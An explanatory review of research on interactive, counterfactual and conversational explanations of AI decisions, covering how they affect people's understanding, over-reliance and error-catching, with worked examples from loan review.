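*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 user studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques into three classes. Selective techniques let people choose what to see, for example by asking for more answers. Mutable techniques let them alter something, for example by excluding or weighting features, and dialogic techniques let them converse. The review found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and system, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted.

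### An experiment designed for equal information

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, aimed to give participants equal information, so that any difference in scores would come from control over the search. Their 64 participants were students, mostly on technical or engineering courses, and worked with an artificial dataset of five inputs, A to E, and an outcome, F. A, B and C determined F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F. The letters kept participants from relying on common sense, as the unnamed attributes had in Cheng and colleagues' admissions study.

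Participants had 30 minutes to work out these relationships from ten cases. Each click of a button produced ten counterfactuals for the selected case. The program was a modified DiCE with the reward for variety switched off, so it looked for the smallest weighted change that altered the outcome:

distance = the sum, over every feature i, of wᵢ × |change in feature i| ÷ range of feature i

The three groups differed in who set the weights w. In the fixed version, every weight stayed at its default. In the randomised version, the program moved the sliders before each search, with a 15% chance of excluding each feature, and participants could see the sliders but not move them. In the user-controlled version, participants moved the sliders themselves. Including the randomised group was a clever design choice because its members saw the effects of many settings without choosing any.

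| Average | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets generated) | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

People with control explored twice as much as the fixed group, but neither objective understanding nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. The test of understanding covered which inputs affected F, what the model would predict for new cases, and which change would reverse a prediction. People with control reported significantly lower understanding than the fixed group and significantly more frustration than both other groups.

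Kölmel and colleagues had expected the randomised group to understand the most. It did spend the longest on each case, at 114 seconds compared with 52 for the user-controlled group, perhaps because people were looking for a logic behind the random settings. Participants with control excluded features about a third of the times they could, more than twice the rate in the randomised version. The researchers interpret this as a way of coping with complexity.

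Each group had only about 21 people. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control on test scores, compared with the fixed version, runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is possible.

The task may also have been too easy for control to matter. A search for the smallest change is unlikely to alter D or E, and the interface marked unchanged features with a dash, so the fixed group could probably find much of the answer by noticing two columns full of dashes. Users would have more to discover in a real lender's model with dozens of related inputs.

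The groups probably did not have equal information. Everyone could generate as many sets as they liked, but the fixed group's searches always used the same weights, so repeated clicks probably gave similar answers. That group generated about one set for each case it selected. By a rough calculation from the averages, each person generated 31 sets in the fixed group, 72 in the randomised group and 76 in the user-controlled group. In one passage, Kölmel and colleagues claim equality only for the last two groups. But this imbalance should have helped the people with control, so it doesn't explain why they failed to do better.

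The sliders may have caused some of the frustration. The paper describes them in two incompatible ways. According to one passage, a higher setting makes the search less likely to change a feature, but according to another, it brings the feature's weight close to zero, which would reduce the penalty for changing it and so make a change more likely. If the instructions were equally unclear, participants were struggling with a confusing control, and a better one might have frustrated them less.

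The results don't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that editing an applicant's attributes improved quiz scores. Participants in the Karlsruhe experiment could only influence which cases the program showed them, which is a much less direct way to test a guess than entering a case of their own and seeing the prediction.

### More to explore and more to untangle

An earlier experiment also found that exploration pleased people without teaching them much. In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (2022), Bove, Aigrain and colleagues asked 80 people to advise a fictional customer on the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw cards showing how much each feature raised or lowered her price. One group saw only these cards. A second could also sort them and open a page showing the price for other values, such as a different car.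 A third got context instead, including an actuary's notes on why each feature matters and a card stating that the model did not use gender. A fourth got both the interactive features and the context.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards and context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards, context and exploration | 15.05 | 4.79 |

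Exploration significantly raised satisfaction but not understanding, even though it gave people extra information. Context also raised satisfaction, and its effect on understanding narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Exploration may have failed to improve understanding partly because many of the test questions could be answered from the basic cards, which already showed whether a feature affected Marianne's price and in which direction. Few questions seem to have required knowing what would happen if a feature changed, which was the only thing the extra pages could show.

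Changing several things at once can make an explanation harder to follow. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a program that identifies birds. In one version, participants could edit six parts of a bird, such as the colour of its wing, and watch the prediction and explanation change. Each part had two options, making 64 possible birds. Half the participants found this version overwhelming, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of different edits. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit at a time and restored the original before trying another.

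Still, 20 of the 24 found the editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to correct a misreading of a static chart. Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, so some of the confusion might have passed with practice. The survey showed no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the model, and the study did not test whether they could predict what it would do.

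One study suggests greater benefits from a more responsive search. *The Role of User Feedback in Enhancing Understanding and Trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) used a game-like website to compare DiCE with UFCE, a counterfactual program based on user feedback. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment and stayed in the analysis, including 24 in a control group. The researchers report that UFCE improved people's learning experience. Kölmel and colleagues cite this as evidence for counterfactuals with feedback over those without, but Suffian and colleagues describe both programs as driven by user input. The study therefore compares two ways of using people's input, and UFCE's advantage could come from the quality of its suggestions.

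Suffian and colleagues also found that people relied on UFCE's suggestions significantly more than on DiCE's, which is an advantage only if the suggestions were good.

Another approach is to drop the automatic search and let the user look for a change. Beretta's doctoral thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), presents the Feature Space Navigator, in which people modify features directly and judge for themselves which changes are plausible. The tool has no built-in constraints because Beretta argues that the effort a change takes is subjective. Choudhury and colleagues' interviews support that argument. But the thesis evaluates the tool through worked examples on standard datasets, and only a user study could show whether the tool helps people find better changes or understand the model better.

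### Asking the model questions

In a conversation, users don't have to find the right slider. Conversation can also serve people with different aims, such as a developer looking for a bug and an applicant contesting a refusal. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* found that follow-up conversations improved people's comprehension of static explanations, while reading alone did not. This suggests that some confusion comes from details no one can anticipate when writing a fixed text.

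*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a model. A language model translates the question into a short command, ordinary software runs the command, and a template turns the result into a sentence. For example, a user can ask what happens to predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rises by 10. The program selects those patients, changes their BMI, runs the diabetes model again and reports that the share with a diabetes prediction rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. Other commands generate counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's errors.

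The language model only translates the question into a command, so it can't make up the numbers in the answer. But if it mistranslates the question, the user gets an accurate answer to something they didn't ask. On three sets of test questions, the best translator produced exactly the right command between 63.5% and 76.8% of the time. Those models were small by current standards, and today's would probably do much better, but it would still be sensible to show users how the program interpreted their question. TalkToModel does this by restating the group and the change in its answers.

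Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a conventional dashboard. They tested 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine-learning training, and 13 people with graduate-level machine-learning training. They gave each participant five questions per interface. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. Counting unanswered questions as failures, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

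These are large gains, but participants were answering factual questions about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps to find the most important features. They didn't have to go through those steps in the conversation. The study didn't test whether the conversation would help a nurse notice a wrong diagnosis.

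In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult the same five kinds of explanation, including a what-if tool and a counterfactual, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. The plain chat used buttons and menus. The second version added reminders of the features the participant had relied on at first. The third used GPT-4 and accepted free text.

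The last column below shows relative self-reliance (right first answers kept when the AI was wrong).

| Interface | Average minutes | Final accuracy | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 29% |
| Plain chat | 52 | 67% | 23% |
| Chat with reminders | 45 | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 63% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none matched the AI's 70%. But every explanation interface made people significantly more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The GPT-4 group did this significantly more than the dashboard group, despite spending almost twice as long on the study.

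He and colleagues found no significant difference in self-reported understanding between the dashboard and the two button-based chats, so their results don't support the claim in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding compared with the dashboard. On their objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. But that measure compared the three features people said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. Someone who understood the AI's reasoning and rejected it would get a low score, so the results on reliance are stronger evidence than the results on understanding.

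### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to believe we understand a complex system in more detail than we do. Researchers often test for it by asking people to rate their understanding, write out an explanation and then rate themselves again. If the rating falls, the first one was probably inflated.

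He and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations produced this illusion in their participants, who then trusted the AI too much. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported more understanding tended to over-rely more. But the researchers didn't measure the illusion directly, and people could have switched because several charts seemed like stronger evidence than their first impression. The GPT-4 group didn't report more trust than the other chat groups, so trust ratings would not have identified it as the group most likely to give up right answers.

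Kölmel and colleagues suggest that their fixed group, which had the least control and the highest self-reported understanding, may have had an illusion of understanding. That interpretation is questionable because the group's members weren't obviously overconfident. Their average rating was close to the middle of the scale, and they answered more than three-quarters of the test correctly. The user-controlled group may instead have underestimated itself. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", which could refer to the model or to the program generating the counterfactuals, and the user-controlled group, which had sliders, had more of that program to understand.

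The feeling of understanding may depend partly on how smoothly an interface works. In one experiment, awkward sliders lowered this feeling, while Bove and colleagues' easily browsed cards raised satisfaction without raising scores. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers should study a conversation's timing, tone and persona as part of an explanation's effect. If they are right, a test of a conversational tool should include deliberately wrong advice delivered in the same pleasant manner.

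### What guidance could add

Kölmel and colleagues propose telling users what each adjustment would help them find out, starting with sensible defaults, and suggesting what-if tests where they would be informative. Their experiment shows why this might help. A participant who excluded A, B and C together would have left the search with only D and E, which had no effect on the outcome. The search should then have failed, giving strong evidence that D and E don't matter. But the interface reported a failed search as an error caused by overly restrictive settings, so participants could easily have thought they had made a mistake and missed what the result showed.

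Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a good default view, fewer options and only one edit at a time. Single edits would make each effect easier to see, but the applicant with too much debt and an unverified income would still be refused whichever one they changed. A better default might be to start with single edits and suggest a combination when none of them changes the decision.

Two experiments have tested some forms of guidance. The reminders in He and colleagues' second chat prompted people to compare their own criteria with the AI's and to look up how one of those criteria affected its predictions. They did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance over the plain chat. Bove and colleagues' added context, which included instructions for reading the explanations, came close to improving understanding. But it also included facts about insurance, so the instructions may not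 explain the result. Neither experiment tested a suggested sequence of edits.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that free exploration will lead people to what they need to know. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, they propose pairing explanations so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other. A counterfactual might suggest lowering blood pressure and exercising more to reduce a predicted heart risk, and a reader could conclude that blood pressure and inactivity are the main causes of the prediction. A second explanation would show that cholesterol contributed more. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested such pairs on users.

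Useful guidance for the refused loan applicant could be a single instruction: "Lock every entry you know is correct, then search again." If the applicant locked income and job tenure, the program would return the missed payment, and the applicant would know which record to dispute. Researchers could test the instruction by planting errors like this one in some files and counting how many people find them with and without it.

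## Whether probing helps people catch wrong decisions

A what-if tool can show a reviewer that the clerk's mistaken record of a missed payment caused the applicant's refusal, because deleting the record raises the score from 8 to 11, above the cut-off of 10. It can't show that the record is false, since deleting it would raise the score to 11 even if the applicant had missed the payment. The reviewer still needs outside evidence, such as a bank statement, to establish that.

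A reviewer can use probing to decide which facts to check. An understated income or time in the job could also have caused this refusal, so all three entries are worth checking. Another applicant, with an income of $20,000, two years in the job and one missed payment, scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. Deleting the missed payment raises the score only to 6, so an error in that entry alone can't have changed the decision. A reviewer with 100 files and time to check 30 records could use edits like these to choose the 30. Edits can also show which approvals to check. Someone with the first applicant's income and time in the job but no missed payments scores 11, and a single unrecorded missed payment would have meant a refusal.

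Edits can also expose a rule that the reviewer knows to be wrong. Suppose the file includes the date of each missed payment, and the lender's policy is to ignore any more than six years old. The reviewer changes a date from last month to eight years ago, and the score stays at 8. The program evidently doesn't use the dates. The reviewer can catch this without a bank statement by comparing the program's behaviour with the written policy.

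In both cases, the reviewer has something to compare the model with. When the record is accurate and the program follows the policy, but a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, the reviewer has no such comparison, and no edit they can make will reveal the mistake.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone ("complementary performance") only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's recommendation. In their main example, an AI has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. They can then accept the answers that pass and work only on the mazes where the drawn path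 fails. This can produce complementary performance even if the AI is usually less accurate than the person.

Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. Take the problem of colouring a network of dots with three colours so that no two connected dots match. With 20 dots there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings, and finding a valid one may take a long search. But if somebody hands over a colouring and the network has 40 connections, 40 comparisons are enough to check it. (Computers solve ordinary mazes quickly, so for mazes the comparison is really about human effort.)

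The maze also shows how easily this advantage disappears. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to the recommended exit helps little, because the person still has to measure the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would work, but they haven't tested this, and the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

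The same style of explanation can help people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader may miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words may have driven the AI's answer, but they don't show whether it is right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer) less important than checkability. If the AI had guessed "Ulm" and looked up the sentence afterwards, its explanation would be unfaithful but just as useful for checking the answer.

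Loan decisions are much more like film reviews than mazes. A missed payment is a believable reason for refusing someone, so seeing it won't alert a reviewer to the clerk's mistake. Even when an explanation contains an obvious error, the decision can still be right, as it was for the applicant whose two clerical errors cancelled out. Nobody can be sure who will repay, either, and Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting crime.

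They also draw on research into groups. On a maths puzzle, one person with the right answer can usually convince the others if the group shares a system of reasoning and has enough information to solve the problem. The other members must also know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The reviewer with the clerk's error doesn't have enough information because the bank statement isn't in the file, and better explanations of the score would not add it.

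### How good is the evidence for the theory?

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either alone. The tasks in those five were quiz trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show complementary performance. The remaining three did, but it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

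The match is perfect across 29 results, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, with the published results available to them. They also describe checkability as a matter of degree, which a yes or no can't capture. The five successes mostly involve questions with definite answers that someone can look up or trace, while many of the failures involve forecasting what a person will do. The results may therefore depend more on the task than on the explanation. The table also isn't a very direct test of what-if tools, since it lists an experiment with live editing simply as "feature importance".

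A better test varies how hard an explanation is to check within one task. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, is based on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against simply deferring to the AI. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance in some situations. This supports Fok and Weld's theory and also explains why a checkable explanation might fail, since people may not bother to check it if doing so takes too much effort.

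A small experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Explanations that weighted each feature increased over-reliance. Explanations that showed two similar past cases, with both the AI's prediction and the correct answer, reduced it, and people and the AI together did better than either alone. Users can't verify a prediction from two similar cases, but they can see when the AI has been getting cases like this wrong. The participants were mostly highly educated and experienced with machine learning, so the result may not carry over to the public. Still, explanations may not need to establish the right answer if they give people good evidence about when to doubt the AI.

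This also suggests that what-if tools could be improved by showing what happened to past borrowers similar to the edited applicant. Because the edited applicant has no known outcome, testing one shows the reviewer only how the model behaves. Past borrowers' outcomes would also give the reviewer information about the model's mistakes.

### Thousands of people and a live editor

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan tested whether editing inputs improves people's decisions on tasks with known correct answers. The three tasks were predicting whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and choosing a person's profession from a list of five after reading a short biography.

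The researchers also tested whether people could help when a model is given cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, they trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then drew half of the test cases from younger people. For the biographies, the unfamiliar cases were texts shorter than any in the training data. This table shows the percentage of correct answers before any collaboration.

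| Task | Model, familiar cases | People alone, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 68.4 | 60.9 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 68.4 |

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups of 216. They practised on a few cases and then judged 20 more in a test. One group had no help at any point. Two groups practised with a static explanation, which gave the model's prediction and coloured the features that supported or opposed it. In the test, one of these groups kept the static explanation and the other had no help. The other three groups practised with an editor. In the test, one kept the editor, one had the static explanation and one had no help. The editor let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography,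 and watch the prediction change.

Live editing did not improve accuracy over static explanations in any task. In the two crime tasks, no group differed significantly from any other, including the group with no help. In the biography task, having help during the test raised accuracy, but static and interactive help did not differ significantly. Every group did worse than the model on familiar cases, and none did significantly better than the model on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues chose the group sizes to give a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect, so they probably didn't miss a large benefit.

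Editing didn't reduce over-reliance either. In the pretrial task, people who had the editor throughout over-relied more than any other group, although not significantly more than those who had static explanations throughout. On familiar cases in that task, they agreed with the model significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Yet in both crime tasks, people rated live editing significantly more useful than static explanations. Participants who used the editor took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

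The editor may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In an exploratory analysis of the pretrial task, people who had used it were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their own decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions, which predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, people who had used the editor named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce people's biases, though they note that race helped to predict the recorded outcomes in the reoffending data.

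An earlier pilot, in which 15 people talked through their decisions, showed how a reviewer can be mistaken about which rules are wrong. The pretrial model had learned that people accused of violent offences were less likely to break the terms of their release. One participant thought this must be backwards. The pattern could be true, perhaps because such defendants have more to lose, but the participants found it hard to make sense of. They had only their intuition to judge it by, whereas a loan reviewer who discovers that a program ignores payment dates can look up the policy.

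The tasks also gave people almost nothing to check the model's predictions against. Participants saw only the seven facts about a defendant that the model used, and couldn't consult court files or interview anyone. To protect privacy, the pretrial data included only defendants whose seven recorded facts matched those of at least two other people. If one of them kept to the terms of release and another didn't, editing the inputs could not have revealed the difference. Fok and Weld criticise the usual measure of over-reliance with a similar example, in which two loan applications are identical but only one borrower defaults. Under that measure, accepting the same advice is appropriate for one borrower and over-reliance for the other. They would rather measure whether the person relied on their own judgement or the model's, whichever was more likely to be right.

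So the experiment is strong evidence that live editing doesn't help lay people forecast crime from a handful of facts, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps them find a clerical error, because no participant had to find one. The loan experiment by He and colleagues, which included a what-if tool, had no planted false records either.

### A small study with the opposite result

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, reported that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on AI. Seven therapists, averaging about 13 years' experience, and ten students with no experience of stroke care watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. The participants judged how far each person could move and whether they compensated, for example by leaning the trunk.

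Each participant used two versions of an AI system, in random order, and judged eight cases with each. They gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's. One version showed the three features that most influenced the AI's assessment, in a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added written counterfactuals, generated with DiCE, such as how much smaller certain shoulder and elbow measurements would have to be for the AI to lower its score. Participants could not enter their own changes, so the study did not test live what-if editing.

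Lee and Chew chose the eight cases in each version so that the AI was right on only three. With counterfactuals, participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions out of 136, the 21% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. This figure combines two effects, because people rejected more of the AI's wrong outputs but also more of its right ones. The table uses the published counts to separate them.

| | Therapists | Students |
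|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs seen in each version | 35 | 50 |
| Additional wrong outputs rejected with counterfactuals | 11 (31%) | 28 (56%) |
| Right outputs seen in each version | 21 | 30 |
| Additional right outputs rejected with counterfactuals | 6 (29%) | 4 (13%) |

The therapists seem to have become more sceptical of the AI's outputs, whether right or wrong, which improved their results because the AI was wrong most of the time. The students became much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If an AI were right on 80 of 100 cases, and participants as a whole changed their behaviour by the same proportions as in the study, they would reject about 9 more wrong outputs but also 16 more right ones, leaving them worse off overall. People might well be less suspicious of a more accurate system, but we can't tell from the study.

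The benefit looks smaller in Lee and Chew's F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses. When the AI was wrong, the students' score fell by 18.0 points after they saw its output with the feature chart, and by 14.0 with counterfactuals added. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points respectively. The smaller drops with counterfactuals are a modest improvement compared with the 28 extra wrong outputs that students rejected. This may be because the counts appear to treat every rejection of a wrong output as a right decision, although someone could reject one wrong score and give another.

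Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with the feature chart and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew note that the lower rating is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5%. This is encouraging, although general scepticism would also have lowered the rating. Participants also took longer over each decision with counterfactuals (75 seconds instead of 57) and found that version more frustrating.

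### Why the results differ

The stroke videos gave participants independent evidence. A participant who read that the AI's score depended on the patient's elbow movement could watch the elbow again. Participants in the crime tasks could only return to the numbers that the model had already used. The stroke task is also closer to loan review, provided the lender gives the reviewer bank statements and payslips along with the score.

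Expertise changes what people can do with that evidence. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested four types of explanation on predictions of reoffending, a subject people feel they know something about, and of forest type. They measured whether each improved people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty and the calibration of their trust, meaning how closely trust follows the AI's accuracy. On the forest task, many of the explanations improved none of these. On the more familiar task, showing each feature's contribution did best, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve the calibration of trust. This conflicts with Lee and Chew's conclusion, but participants who predicted reoffending had no video to watch.

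Evidence can mislead experts too. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, but adding a heat map of the relevant part of the image reduced it. Radiologists had separately rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, factually correct explanations made participants more likely to agree with it. A true detail, like the loan applicant's three years in the job, can make a false conclusion more convincing. A reviewer has to check both that the facts are true and that they support the decision.

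Another obvious difference is whether people decide first. Someone who has already assessed a patient can notice that the AI disagrees, and may look at its explanation more critically. But Lee and Chew's participants decided first in both versions, so this can't explain why counterfactuals changed their decisions. Participants in He and colleagues' study also decided first, and the explanation interfaces still made them more likely to give up a right answer. People who have made an initial judgement still need a reason to defend it.

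Finally, people may not use an editor, or may use it without a purpose. Participants in Liu and colleagues' pilot tended either to leave it alone or to play with it excessively. "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," one said. The researchers added a demonstration video and a counter of the cases each participant had tried the editor on, but these didn't produce a benefit in the main experiment. People can see a counterfactual without having to think of an edit, which may be part of its advantage in the stroke study. Cheng and colleagues found that editing helped people understand an admissions model, but their participants were preparing for a quiz about it.

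In a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer, when a feature in the explanation seemed to discredit the prediction, or when they recognised a kind of case the AI was likely to handle badly. Editing a defendant's age gives a person little basis for any of these judgements unless they already know how age should affect the prediction.

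### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice because they don't examine it, a designer can slow them down. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs with 199 crowd workers. One hid the AI's suggestion until the user clicked a button, a simple form of progressive disclosure. Another asked users for a decision before showing the suggestion, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

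Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that was lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. The figures below cover only the choice of ingredient to remove. "Ordinary explanation" combines two designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, one of which also showed a confidence level when the AI was uncertain.

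| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough calculation from the averages, people with forced thinking chose correctly on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those with ordinary explanations, so forced thinking seems to have made people less accurate on these meals. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a hospital, where some errors do much more harm than others.

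Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got both ingredients right 11% of the time with designs that forced them to think, up from 2%. For everyone else the increase was from 3% to 6%, which wasn't significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove. Participants found the designs that forced them to think significantly more complex. An article in Communications of the ACM, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such designs better than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems.

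Later experiments have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support on 108 people who answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Before seeing any support, people who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer almost half the time when the AI gave bad advice. Asking users to rate their own confidence increased their engagement, and having the AI ask them questions came close to doing so, but neither significantly improved accuracy. Each group had only 18 people, and the paper is inconsistent about whether written explanations improved accuracy, so the study is at most weak evidence against forcing users to think.

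*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests explanations that leave out a part for users to complete. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. This fits Fok and Weld's guess that drawing 90% of a path through a maze would still make the answer much easier to check. People can check a path or a spelling for themselves, so the result may not extend to credit scores. For the refused loan, requiring the reviewer to open the source document for any entry that could reverse the decision would be more useful than forcing a pause.

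### Evidence for and against each option

Miller, who wrote *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, has proposed a more radical change, in which the system stops recommending an answer. This evaluative approach gives people evidence for and against each option and lets them decide. Fok and Weld see it as a way of forcing people to think, which may keep them from fixing on the first answer they see. It resembles their proposal for the maze with three exits, where the person needs to see a path to each exit to compare them.

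For the refused applicant, such a system might list the income and three years in the job as evidence for approval, and one missed payment as evidence against. It could add that the missed payment was entered by hand with no document attached. The reviewer would see the weakness in the case for refusal without first reading that the computer had refused the loan. However, the system would draw on the same faulty file. If it left out where the entry came from, the missed payment would look as reliable as the income. The system's designers also decide which evidence to include, so people could still rely too much on that selection.

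*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested something close to this idea, but kept the recommendation and added a case against it. When the researchers showed these counter-explanations only to users whose trust was high, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8–20%. Showing them all the time was less effective, and in one setting highly trusting users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The paper suggests that people may stop examining counter-explanations that always appear, a problem that would also affect a standing list of pros and cons.

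These results support intervening selectively, but a reviewer's high trust in a score doesn't mean the score is likely to be wrong. That trust may be justified, and a reviewer may already distrust a score that is wrong. In lending, it would make more sense to show the counter-argument when changing a single unverified entry could reverse the decision. A what-if search can find those entries automatically, which may be more useful than waiting for a busy reviewer to experiment with it.

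### Finding faults in the model itself

Fok and Weld limit their theory to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice. They expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing, where the aim is to find a fault in the model. For example, the researcher who found a bug from a flat curve in the What-If Tool didn't need to know the right answer in any case. A developer who finds that the loan program ignores payment dates can correct the score of everyone with an old missed payment without knowing which of them will repay.

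*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) separates model improvement from reliance and judges explanations for each purpose by different results. Its example of model improvement is an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals changed a model's training data and retrained it. One group saw explanations of the data, including quality problems, and another saw which features and rules the model relied on. A third group saw both and produced significantly more accurate models than the other two. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without any. It does suggest that domain experts with no special training in machine learning can find faults when they see the data and the model's behaviour together.

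Kenny and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment with language models in place of the healthcare professionals, which would make such tests much cheaper. For 12 of the 14 models, the three kinds of explanation tended to rank in the same order as in the human results, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. Testing whether an explanation helps people find faults therefore still requires human participants.

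## Stepping through a language model's reasoning

Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant's file to a language model instead of a scoring formula. The model writes a few hundred words about the income, the three years in the job and the missed payment, then recommends refusal. This chain of thought reads like an explanation, so the designer mainly has to arrange it. The screen might show a one-sentence summary that expands into the full text, a list of steps with a "next" button, or a graph that links each step to the ones it relies on.

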